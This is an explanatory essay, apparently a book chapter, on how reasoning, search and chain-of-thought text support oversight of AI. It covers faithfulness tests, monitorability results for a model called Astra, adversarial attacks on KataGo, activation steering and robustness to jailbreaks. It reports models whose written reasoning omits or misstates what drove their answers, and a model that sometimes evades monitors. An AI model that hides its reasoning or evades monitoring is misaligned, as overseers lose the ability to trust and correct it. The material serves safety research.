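In the forgotten puzzles, a habit overrode a correct plan. A supervisor reading a chain of thought may face a different problem, where the text gives a good reason for an answer but the model chose that answer for another reason.

Nobody can directly observe the reasoning a model used, so researchers test faithfulness by looking for signs that the model's written explanation differs from it.

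One common test plants a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the cue influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on multiple-choice questions. When the cue changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1 still left out a decisive influence 41% of the time, and Chua and Evans note that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness.

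Whether a model mentions an influence may also depend on the kind of influence. Cornish and Rogers's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that R1, given hints on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The first figure is encouraging for monitoring bad influences, but the second means that someone trying to find out how R1 solved a puzzle would usually be misled.

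Planted cues are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions without them. For example, researchers could ask a model whether one river is longer than another, and separately whether the second is longer than the first. If it answers yes both times, with a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments can't have decided the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

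In a third kind of test, researchers edit the chain of thought, much as they edit activations, and check whether the answer changes. They may cut the reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake. If a model gives the same answer without the steps that supposedly support it, those steps weren't necessary. *Lie to Me* concludes from earlier work that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model.

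### How well monitors can use the text

A monitor needs to see only enough of a model's reasoning to answer a particular question, such as whether the model cheated. Researchers call reasoning's ability to support such answers monitorability. It can differ from faithfulness, because everything a model writes may be true and still leave out the one fact that the monitor needs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tests what a monitor can learn from Astra's chain of thought. Astra performs a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. The questions cover whether a planted hint affected the answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, and whether its output has some property, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. OpenAI compares monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions and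 final answer, or everything.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. This product is the square of the two shares' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

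OpenAI announced the decline in monitorability on September 3, 2026, the day it released Astra. Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most lengths of chain of thought, though the gap narrowed in longer ones. Astra more often wrote a short chain of thought, or almost none, and left out the evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI thinks Astra has less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words.

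In two of the tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when its reasoning was just as long. The planted influence changed how often Astra gave each answer, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of that influence. This is worse for a supervisor than an empty chain of thought, because nothing in the text indicates that a reason is missing.

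Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's answers acknowledged the planted influence more often in two of the tests. But monitors that saw everything generally did worse. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required it to write out.

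OpenAI stresses that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also says it will not let monitorability fall below a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. Its chief scientist said he was "deeply worried by the trend" (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Several safety experts told Fortune they were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent its design might set for other companies. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

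### Three questions for each system

The table compares what people can learn from each kind of record. "Network alone" means a policy network without search. Researchers study this network through its activations.

| | AlphaZero-type search | MuZero's search | Network alone | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Why this action?** | It had the most visits. The log gives the lines and values behind them, but not the reasons for the values. | It had the most visits, but the values belong to hidden states that may not match real positions. | Experiments can find calculations that contributed, but another influence may have decided. | The text often gives a reason, which may not be the real one. |
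| **Why not that one?** | The log shows the replies that count against it, if the search visited it enough. | The log shows low values, but the lines behind them may include impossible moves. | Reading each layer can show where a move lost first place, but not fully why. | The text may say why, or may not mention the alternative at all. |
| **What would change it?** | Anyone can change a value, a setting or the position and rerun the search. | The same, except that nobody can reliably edit a position inside the tree. | Researchers can change the activations and see what happens, often with side effects. | Researchers can edit the text or the prompt and see whether the answer changes. |

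## Which controls on a search program have a counterpart in a trained planner

A supervisor who reads a plan and objects to it needs a way to change it. The table lists five controls on a game engine that work without retraining, each with the closest equivalent available to the operator of a language model.

| Control on an engine | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Cap the visits | Limit the number of reasoning tokens |
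| Forbid certain moves | Filter the output or restrict the tools |
| Replace the evaluation | Give an instruction |
| Replay a decision exactly | Fix how the software samples tokens |
| Switch the search off | Switch the written reasoning off |

### Limits on visits and on tokens

An engine can stop searching at any moment and still choose a move, because its visit counts are always up to date. More visits generally make it stronger, so capping visits is a way to adjust its strength. Even a very low cap won't make it a weak player, though, because the network plays well without search.

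A token limit cuts off a chain of thought at whatever point it has reached. If the reasoning in the parcel example had stopped after step 2, courier A would have been the only workable option in the text. A token limit also restricts only what the model writes. GPT-5.4 could trace up to seven steps of a star graph with its written reasoning switched off, and no token limit would have prevented that.

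Developers can train a model to follow a more precise budget. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) taught a language model to write out a chess search as text. The prompt specified how many moves to look ahead and how many to consider in each position. On a sample of 5,980 positions, the model's tree had the right shape 99.6% of the time, which leaves about 24 trees with the wrong shape. A search program, by contrast, exceeds its visit cap only if it has a bug.

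### Forbidden moves and filtered outputs

To forbid a move, an operator deletes it from the program's list of legal moves. If the program deletes it throughout the search tree, the search also excludes plans that depend on playing it later. For example, a chess engine that is forbidden to castle won't choose a move that leads to a position where only castling would save its king.

A search program can block a chess move completely because each move has exactly one name. The software that runs a language model can block a token just as completely by setting its probability to zero, but a harmful message can be worded in many ways, so the model can use a synonym instead. Many filters therefore use a second network to check the whole output, but that network makes mistakes.

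Restricting tools is a better match. An AI agent sends an email or makes a payment by writing a request that an ordinary program carries out, and that program can be set to block the request. This restriction is about as firm as deleting a chess move if each tool does one well-defined thing. If a tool runs arbitrary commands on a computer, nobody can list all the actions it allows.

A filter also acts later than a ban inside a search tree. The model plans without accounting for the ban, reaches the blocked step, and may then look for another way to get the same result. An instruction reaches the model before it plans, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

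### A new evaluation or a new instruction

An operator can replace the value network with any function that scores positions, and the search will then favor moves that lead to high-scoring positions. But the old policy network still supplies the priors, which can delay the effect.

Suppose the operator of the engine in the worked example wants it to prefer move C, and supplies an evaluation that returns 1 for C and 0 for A and B. The priors are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the first seven visits, five go to A and two to B, after which all three moves have the same score. With a budget of eight visits, the engine still plays A. With 32 visits, it plays C, which gets at least 23 of them. The new evaluation changes the engine's move only if the search runs long enough to outweigh the priors, which the policy learned under the old evaluation.

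An instruction to a language model enters as text in the same input as everything else, and the same network that learned the old habits determines how much the instruction affects the output. If the model later reads a web page that contains a conflicting instruction, no rule in the software guarantees that it will follow the operator's. Sampling many answers and having a program choose the best is closer to how a game engine works, because the operator can replace the scoring program, but that program can only choose among answers the model produces.

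### Replaying a decision and switching planning off

A search that runs one visit at a time, with a fixed number of visits and a fixed random seed, builds the same tree every time. The operator can change one setting, run the search again, and attribute any difference in the move to that setting. This attribution is less reliable when an engine evaluates several positions at once to save time, because the tree then depends on the order in which the results come back.

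A language model can also reproduce an earlier output exactly if the software always picks the most probable token, or reuses the same random numbers, and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. Shared services often don't meet these conditions because they process many users' requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change one token and then everything after it. The websites and inboxes an AI agent used may also have changed since the original run. Replay still carries over better than the other controls, because the obstacles are mostly practical.

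Switching off an engine's search shows how much the search contributed, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. But when a user switches off a language model's written reasoning, the model still runs a forward pass for every token of its answer. It can reason inside those passes or work through the problem in the answer itself. The switch therefore removes one place where planning happens, and developers have to measure how much planning remains in each model.

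### Retargeting a search inside the network

These controls all act from outside the network. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a control inside it, which he called "Just Retarget the Search". If researchers had excellent tools for reading networks, he argued, they could align an AI in three steps:

1. Find the network's own concept of whatever people want it to aim at, such as the user's intention.
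2. Find the part of the network that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Connect the search to that concept, so that it becomes the goal.

The proposal assumes that networks learn many of the same concepts as people, so that the desired target exists inside the network in a form researchers can identify. It also assumes that training produces a general search process that accepts different goals, as a route planner accepts different destinations.

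If both assumptions hold, the method solves inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its developers chose. Wentworth admits that it doesn't solve which goal to choose, and that he wouldn't trust it with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. Developers would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, before a half-formed search with the wrong goal became dangerous. He thinks that if the assumptions fail, many rival proposals would fail too, and that a system without a general search might not be very dangerous.

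*The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the first assumption. A network may have concepts that correspond to what people care about, but they could be very fuzzy and therefore poor targets for a powerful search.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted the second assumption in a comment on Wentworth's post. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating them, and changing the goal used in the final comparison might have little effect. In the worked example, the old priors likewise kept the engine on move A despite the new evaluation.

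Wentworth replied that rules of thumb often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, a planner can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide for any start and destination. A general search could produce such guides for itself whenever it got a new goal. He also thinks people have such a search, because an employer can ask the same person to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and then to organize weekly online events. But he concedes that people seldom use it and mostly act on stored habits.

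Another commenter gave the example of changing Stockfish's goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its rules for recognizing winning moves would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The search would still run, but it would be far weaker until someone developed rules for the new goal. The commenter argued that even moderate competition between AI systems would make this loss of ability matter.

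### Steering the plans of Sokoban agents

The closest experimental test used the Sokoban networks whose plans researchers could already read. Bush and colleagues tried to make their agent follow a worse plan than its own. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

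For each square they wanted to change, they altered the 32 numbers that a layer stores for it:

new activations = old activations + α · w

Here w is the direction a probe learned for a label such as "the agent will enter from above" or "never", and α sets the strength (1 in the main experiment). The researchers added the "never" direction along the short route and the direction for the appropriate entry label at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They repeated the test with random directions for comparison.

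| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random directions | Box's route | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely between probes, so the evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer. A small steering strength α changed too little, while a large one pushed the activations outside their normal range and steering failed more often. Steering sometimes let the agent solve other levels without the extra thinking time they otherwise required.

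Taufeeque and colleagues controlled the agent better by editing the numbers that directly store its plan than by using a probe. At 10,000 points in play, they tried to make the agent take a different next action. Editing the stored box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Editing the agent's own stored movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. They think probes do worse because they also pick up numbers that merely accompany the plan. Editing the numbers that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but that overrides the plan at the last moment instead of changing it.

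The network also has something like a visit setting. It was trained on 10×10 boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25, where it had failed above 15×15. A larger multiplier could leave the plan stuck in a loop, so this control is much less dependable than a visit cap.

These experiments changed the network's route or how far it could plan, but none gave it a new goal. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function that differs from its training reward. The network lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but the stored paths don't lose value as they get longer. It usually picks the shorter path because that path connects first. In one level, the researchers started it with two routes already drawn to within two squares of the target, and it chose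 the 13-square route over the 7-square one. So someone who wanted to change its preference for short routes would find no stored preference to edit.

Sokoban also makes steering unusually easy. The playable board has 64 squares, the network has separate numbers for each, and a square needs only five labels (four directions and "never"). Researchers can specify the plan they want square by square and see at once whether the agent follows it. A language model's plan has no fixed board. Even for a simple choice like a rhyme, steering changed Qwen-3's choice only about 40% of the time.

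### A search program around a language model

Developers can instead write a search program that calls the model. Schultz and colleagues did this with an MCTS program and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on text records of board games, and they also taught a model to write its own search. For each position the program searched, the model listed the legal moves with their values. It also wrote out the board after each move, so the program needed no separate rules for chess.

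The program turned the values into priors with the formula

P = (1 − ε) · G + ε / m

where G favors the moves with the highest values, m is the number of legal moves, and ε is a small share spread equally over them. Every listed move therefore starts with some chance of a visit. The model's estimated chess rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 visits and 3209 with 2,000. Schultz and colleagues caution that the ratings with search are not accurate, because they are calibrated to fast games that the system is too slow to play.

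Most of the engine controls are available again in such a system. The operator can cap the visits, delete a move from the tree, or use a different evaluation. If the program saves every response from the model, it can also replay a decision exactly, even if the model would respond differently a second time. The log is easier to check than MuZero's because it contains boards instead of hidden states.

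Schultz and colleagues' search program can't verify the model's output. It rejects responses in the wrong format but accepts a wrong board if the format is right. On randomly generated positions unlike those in training, the model wrote the next board correctly 99.6% of the time. At that rate, a tree of 2,000 positions would contain about eight wrong boards. The log also doesn't show how the model arrived at its values, the visit cap doesn't limit planning within a call, and the model still plays very strongly with the search switched off.

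A chess program can consider every legal move, but a search over text can't list every possible next sentence, so the language model has to propose a few. An operator can delete a bad proposal, but the search won't consider a good sentence that the model didn't propose.

### Why exact checkers matter

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, combines a network with search to find mathematical proofs. It writes them in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step and reject invalid ones, so the network can make wrong suggestions without making the final proof wrong.

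An imperfect checker is much less useful than an exact one, especially on hard problems. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate proofs, of which one is correct. An exact checker passes only that one. A checker that also passes 5% of the wrong proofs lets through about 51 in total, and a random choice among them is correct about 2% of the time. Searching longer for the highest score can then turn up more of the checker's mistakes. DeepSeek had a related problem when its value model misjudged partial solutions.

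Exact checkers also help with training. Schultz and colleagues relied on game engines to label their data, and they say it remains an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation. In proofs and board games, a program can also try a step and undo it without lasting effects, whereas an agent can't send an email to see how someone reacts and then take it back.

An exact checker such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement it received. If someone translated the original question into Lean incorrectly, the system may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

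## Whether more search or more reasoning makes a system robust

An engine's value network is also an imperfect checker. Search works around some of its mistakes, and people have hoped that longer reasoning would protect language models similarly. Experiments on the Go engine KataGo give the clearest evidence on when extra search helps, because researchers trained opponents to find KataGo's mistakes and then gave KataGo far more time to avoid them.

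### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far above human level, and it learned through self-play against an opponent that was always trying to win, so they thought training would already have exposed any weakness that was easy to find.

The attacker could only make legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the engine can, but it did not use the network's parameters. KataGo stayed fixed throughout and did not learn from its losses.

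The attacker, or adversary, was itself an AlphaZero-type engine with a much smaller network, which started from random parameters and searched 600 visits per move. Its training differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

- It played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it took the move from KataGo's policy network, so it planned against the opponent it would really face.
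- It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. Later it faced the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

The first adversary used the passing trick and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that took 0.13% of the computation spent on KataGo. Giving KataGo eight visits per move cut the adversary's win rate to 15%. But this adversary modeled KataGo as playing straight from its policy network. When Wang and colleagues had it simulate KataGo's eight-visit search exactly, which takes more computation, it won 88% of the time.

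After Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to forbid harmful passes, the adversary that had exploited those passes lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the adversary's training against the patched engine and got a different attack.

In Go, neighboring stones of one color form a group. The opponent captures a group by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both. A cyclic group is one whose stones form a closed ring. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones and then captures the whole ring.

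KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. Amateurs easily find this defense and use it to beat the adversary. The adversary does not improve when it searches beyond 600 visits, and may get worse.

The results come from the same KataGo network with and without the patch.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
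| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are based on few games, and the true figure at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, the benefit is very small for so much extra search. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

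Humans can exploit the weakness too, and other Go engines share it. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go engines in the same way.

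### Why more search can leave a mistake in place

Wang and colleagues found that for most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring, when it was too late to do anything.

The worked example with moves A, B and C shows why more visits don't fix this. Suppose B actually loses, so its value of 0.5 is wrong. If the network makes the same mistake in every position the search reaches below B, searching longer can't correct the error. B gets 5 of the first 8 visits and 25 of the first 32, so the longer search makes the engine favor the losing move more strongly, raising its share of visits from 63% to 78%.

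Suppose instead that the network is wrong only about the position right after B and correctly returns −1 for every position further down. The second visit to B then lowers its average from 0.5 to −0.25, and that one extra visit is enough to correct the error. After eight visits the split is 6, 2 and 0, and the engine plays A.

The cyclic attack falls between these two cases. Once the ring is captured, the position has changed so much that the network evaluates it correctly. But the search has to reach the capture while the ring can still be saved. If the capture is ten moves away and each player has three plausible moves at every turn, there are 59,049 lines to search. Reaching the capture once isn't enough, because one value of −1 among 24 values of 0.5 lowers the average only to 0.44. The search has to return to that line many times before B loses its lead. KataGo's policy network may also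 rate the adversary's moves as weak, which would delay the search further.

The reason KataGo misjudges rings is less certain. David Wu, its developer, thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on branching groups but fails on closed rings. *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong forum post, questions whether this is the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo solves them when there is no large ring but consistently fails when there is one, which suggests that the ring itself causes the failure.

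A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suspected that miscounted eyes matter more than liberties. If the network passes a partial count of eyes around the ring several times, it may count the same eye more than once. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training games, so the network would then rate the ring as almost certainly safe.

Both explanations are hypotheses about the network's internals. Either one would produce a mistake that repeats in every position where the ring is still on the board, so averaging can't cancel it.

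### Three attempts at a defense

If the fault lies in the network, the obvious remedy is to train it differently. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of doing this. They trained new adversaries against each finished defense, since a real attacker would adapt too.

KataGo's developer had already tried training on cyclic positions. From December 2022 on, a small share of KataGo's self-play games (0.08% at first) began from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But Tseng and colleagues brought an adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92% by training it further against a network with this defense, using 8% as much computation as the defense had used.

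They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but won less often against longer searches.

**Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** The researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, then trained KataGo against that adversary, and did this nine times. In each round of defense, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary. The final network could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The final network was also weaker in ordinary play. The undefended KataGo it started from beat it in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 visits.

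KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it builds its representation of the board from small neighborhoods of points. Wu had suggested that this might be why it fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top human players. A retrained cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

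That result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because the system's only opponent is a copy of itself with the same blind spots, so nothing in training pushes either side to build the rings that would expose them.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* looks more encouraging. It reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers reduced the success rate of a cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. But the test used positions from Wang and colleagues' existing games, and the first defense had already shown that resisting an old attack is easier than resisting a new one.

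Training a network on some cyclic positions does not teach it to handle all of them. These positions differ in the size of the ring, the number of eyes it has, whether the group inside could live, and how many liberties each group has left. A person would see these as minor variations on one idea, but the networks seem to learn them piecemeal, so an adversary needs only one combination that they haven't learned.

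Tseng and colleagues still think a full defense may be possible, given a large enough collection of attacks. The obstacle is computation, since finding new attacks in the repeated rounds took 18 times as much as defending against them.

### How much a doubling of search helps

Tseng and colleagues propose a useful measure of what search contributes. Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which an engine's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, they have an engine with a growing search budget play a copy of itself with a fixed budget. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the engine isn't using that search to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

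Such rates are hard to compare as percentages, because a fall from 97% to 95% may be as hard to achieve as one from 50% to 37%. The table therefore uses odds (wins divided by losses). The last column, calculated from the published win rates, shows the average factor by which the adversary's odds fall each time KataGo's visits double.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Wins with less search | Wins with more search | Odds divided by |
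|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 97.3% (4,096 visits) | 72% (10 million) | 1.26 |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 17.5% (100,000) | 1.36 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) | 1.50 |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) | 1.24 |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) | 1.19 |
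| After nine rounds | "Atari" adversary | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) | 4.7 |

According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling speed is worth around 150 to 250 Elo points in ordinary play, which would cut an opponent's odds of winning by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2. That estimate is for searches of a few hundred visits, and the benefit normally shrinks as searches get longer. Still, a doubling reduces the first five adversaries' odds much less than it would reduce an ordinary opponent's. Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own comparison.

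The adversary in the last row is the exception. They trained it separately against the network that had gone through nine rounds, and named it after the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It also builds a ring, but it relies on KataGo filling the last liberty of its own stones. The punishment comes quickly, which would explain why a moderate search was enough to find it.

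A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, interpreted the gift and atari attacks as pushing the disaster just beyond what the network can detect in one forward pass. Search is well suited to that problem. The sustained cyclic attacks seem to need both a distant disaster and a network that remains confident until it happens.

The table also doesn't show steady progress. The May 2024 network had more training on cyclic positions than the December 2023 network, but it lost more often and gained less from search. However, the two networks faced different adversaries, and the later one may have faced a stronger attack.

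### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has kept improving since then. Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million games to its current training run, and the project released stronger networks in March and April 2026. By August it had also released transformer-based networks, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on any of these networks. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, and their results give no reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, lists circular groups among the positions where Go programs still struggle. The most reasonable guess is that a new attack on a 2026 network would take more resources than the 2022 attack but still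 succeed.

Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, also played an official match against KataGo in 2026. The match provides little evidence about robustness because he received a two-stone handicap and extra time (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

### Longer reasoning in language models

The first large test on reasoning models had much better results than the one on KataGo. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack. They didn't train the models specifically against these attacks or tailor the reasoning to any of them. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attacks tended towards zero.

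Zaremba and colleagues found exceptions where more reasoning didn't help. They also explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

KataGo's history also suggests some caution about the good results. The network of May 2023 looked nearly immune until someone trained an adversary against it. When attacks succeed less often as a model thinks for longer, that result covers only the attacks tested, and an attacker who put great effort into adapting to a model that thinks for that long might do better.

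In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Tong Wu and Xiang (2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They controlled the amount of reasoning with budget forcing, which cuts off or extends a model's chain of thought to reach a chosen length.

They then questioned the earlier work's assumption that the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the attacker can, the effect reverses, and models consistently become less robust as they reason for longer. A rough calculation shows why this might happen. If each page of reasoning has a 1% chance of containing something the attacker wants, 50 pages have about a 39% chance of containing it, even if the final answer is a perfect refusal.

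Hiding the reasoning from users while letting a monitor read it may not be enough to protect a model. Wu and Xiang warn that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning, and that models which use tools in the middle of their reasoning remain vulnerable. A longer chain of reasoning also gives such a model more chances to act before it has finished reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning adds more robustness the closer the parts of an attacked input are to the model's training data. For example, a model may have learned to follow a safety instruction and to understand ordinary inputs. If an attack distorts the input until it resembles nothing in training, the model can't apply the instruction to it, however long it reasons.

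If the hypothesis is right, models that are already robust should gain the most from thinking longer, because earlier training on attacks has made attacked inputs familiar. The paper reports support for this across several models and kinds of attack, including image attacks by someone with full access to the model. When the researchers limited how much the attacker could change an image, less robust models also began to benefit from thinking longer. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the models stayed the same and only the attacked images' distance from the training data changed.

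Longer reasoning can also harm performance when nobody is attacking the model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer, with detailed results for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The same models remained accurate on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers had to build new tasks to expose the problem. Extra reasoning did little damage on an older set of tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, which suggests that size and reasoning length cause different failures.

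All of these studies date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. No comparable measurements seem to exist for the leading models of 2026. This gap matters because those models can do much more inside a forward pass, and the number of tokens they write has become a poorer measure of how much they think.

### Which failures shrink in both kinds of system

More thinking seems to help both engines and language models when the system would judge the outcome correctly but hasn't reached it yet. Search defeats the atari adversary in this way, and it recovers the winning chess moves that Leela's last layers override. A language model may follow a misleading request if it answers at once, but notice that the request conflicts with its instructions if it reasons first. This plausibly explains the results from Zaremba and colleagues, though their experiments measured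 how often attacks succeeded and not why they failed.

Extra thinking does little when the system's judgement is wrong wherever it looks. The cyclic attack is the best example, and the closest match in language models is inputs far from the training data. Language models are probably more vulnerable in this case. KataGo's search applies the rules of Go, so a deep enough search must eventually reach a position where the ring has been captured. A chain of thought has no comparable check against the facts. If the network misreads a request at the start and at every later step, more text may only add arguments for the wrong answer.

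The prediction that robust systems gain more from thinking doesn't clearly hold for KataGo. If it did, the defended networks should gain more from each doubling of search than the undefended one. Two of them did (1.36 and 1.50, against 1.26), but the May 2024 network and the network after nine rounds gained slightly less. The comparison is crude because each network faced a different adversary and some win rates come from 40 or 50 games. Every successful new adversary may also have found positions unfamiliar to the network it attacked, in which case the hypothesis would predict little benefit from search for any of these networks.

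Exposed reasoning has no close counterpart in Go, where the opponent sees only the moves. The nearest is the pass adversary, which raised its win rate from 15% to 88% by simulating KataGo's eight-visit search. There too, anticipating the defender's computation removed most of the protection it provided. But nothing in the search record caused KataGo to lose, whereas a language model's reasoning can contain the information that the model then withholds.

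### An experiment on the cause

So far, the two kinds of system are similar mostly in their curves, and different causes can produce the same curve. Researchers could test for a shared cause by correcting a system's judgement from outside and checking whether extra search or reasoning then starts to help.

In Go, researchers could write a small program that recognizes rings and determines whether they will survive. During the search, the program's result would replace the value network's estimate, but only in positions at least a set number of moves below the current one. The policy network and the rest of the engine would stay the same. If false values are the main problem, KataGo should begin to save its rings once the search reaches the corrected positions, and each doubling of search should help about as much as it does against an ordinary opponent. If KataGo still loses, the policy network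 is probably keeping the search away from the right lines.

For language models, researchers could train a small open model to follow a harmless rule, such as revealing a code word only to people on a list, and leave one type of situation out of training. They would then ask the model directly whether various requests break the rule, and separate the requests it judges correctly from those it misjudges. Finally, they would train a new attacker for each reasoning length, because a fixed attack would make the defense look better than it is.

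If the shared explanation is right, longer reasoning should protect the model on requests it judges correctly and help little on those it misjudges. The researchers would then insert the correct judgement into the chain of thought at a set point. If longer reasoning now also protects the model on the requests it had misjudged, the false judgement caused the failure, as it seems to in KataGo. If the model still reveals the code word with the correct judgement in its chain of thought, the failure occurs in the step from reasoning to answer.
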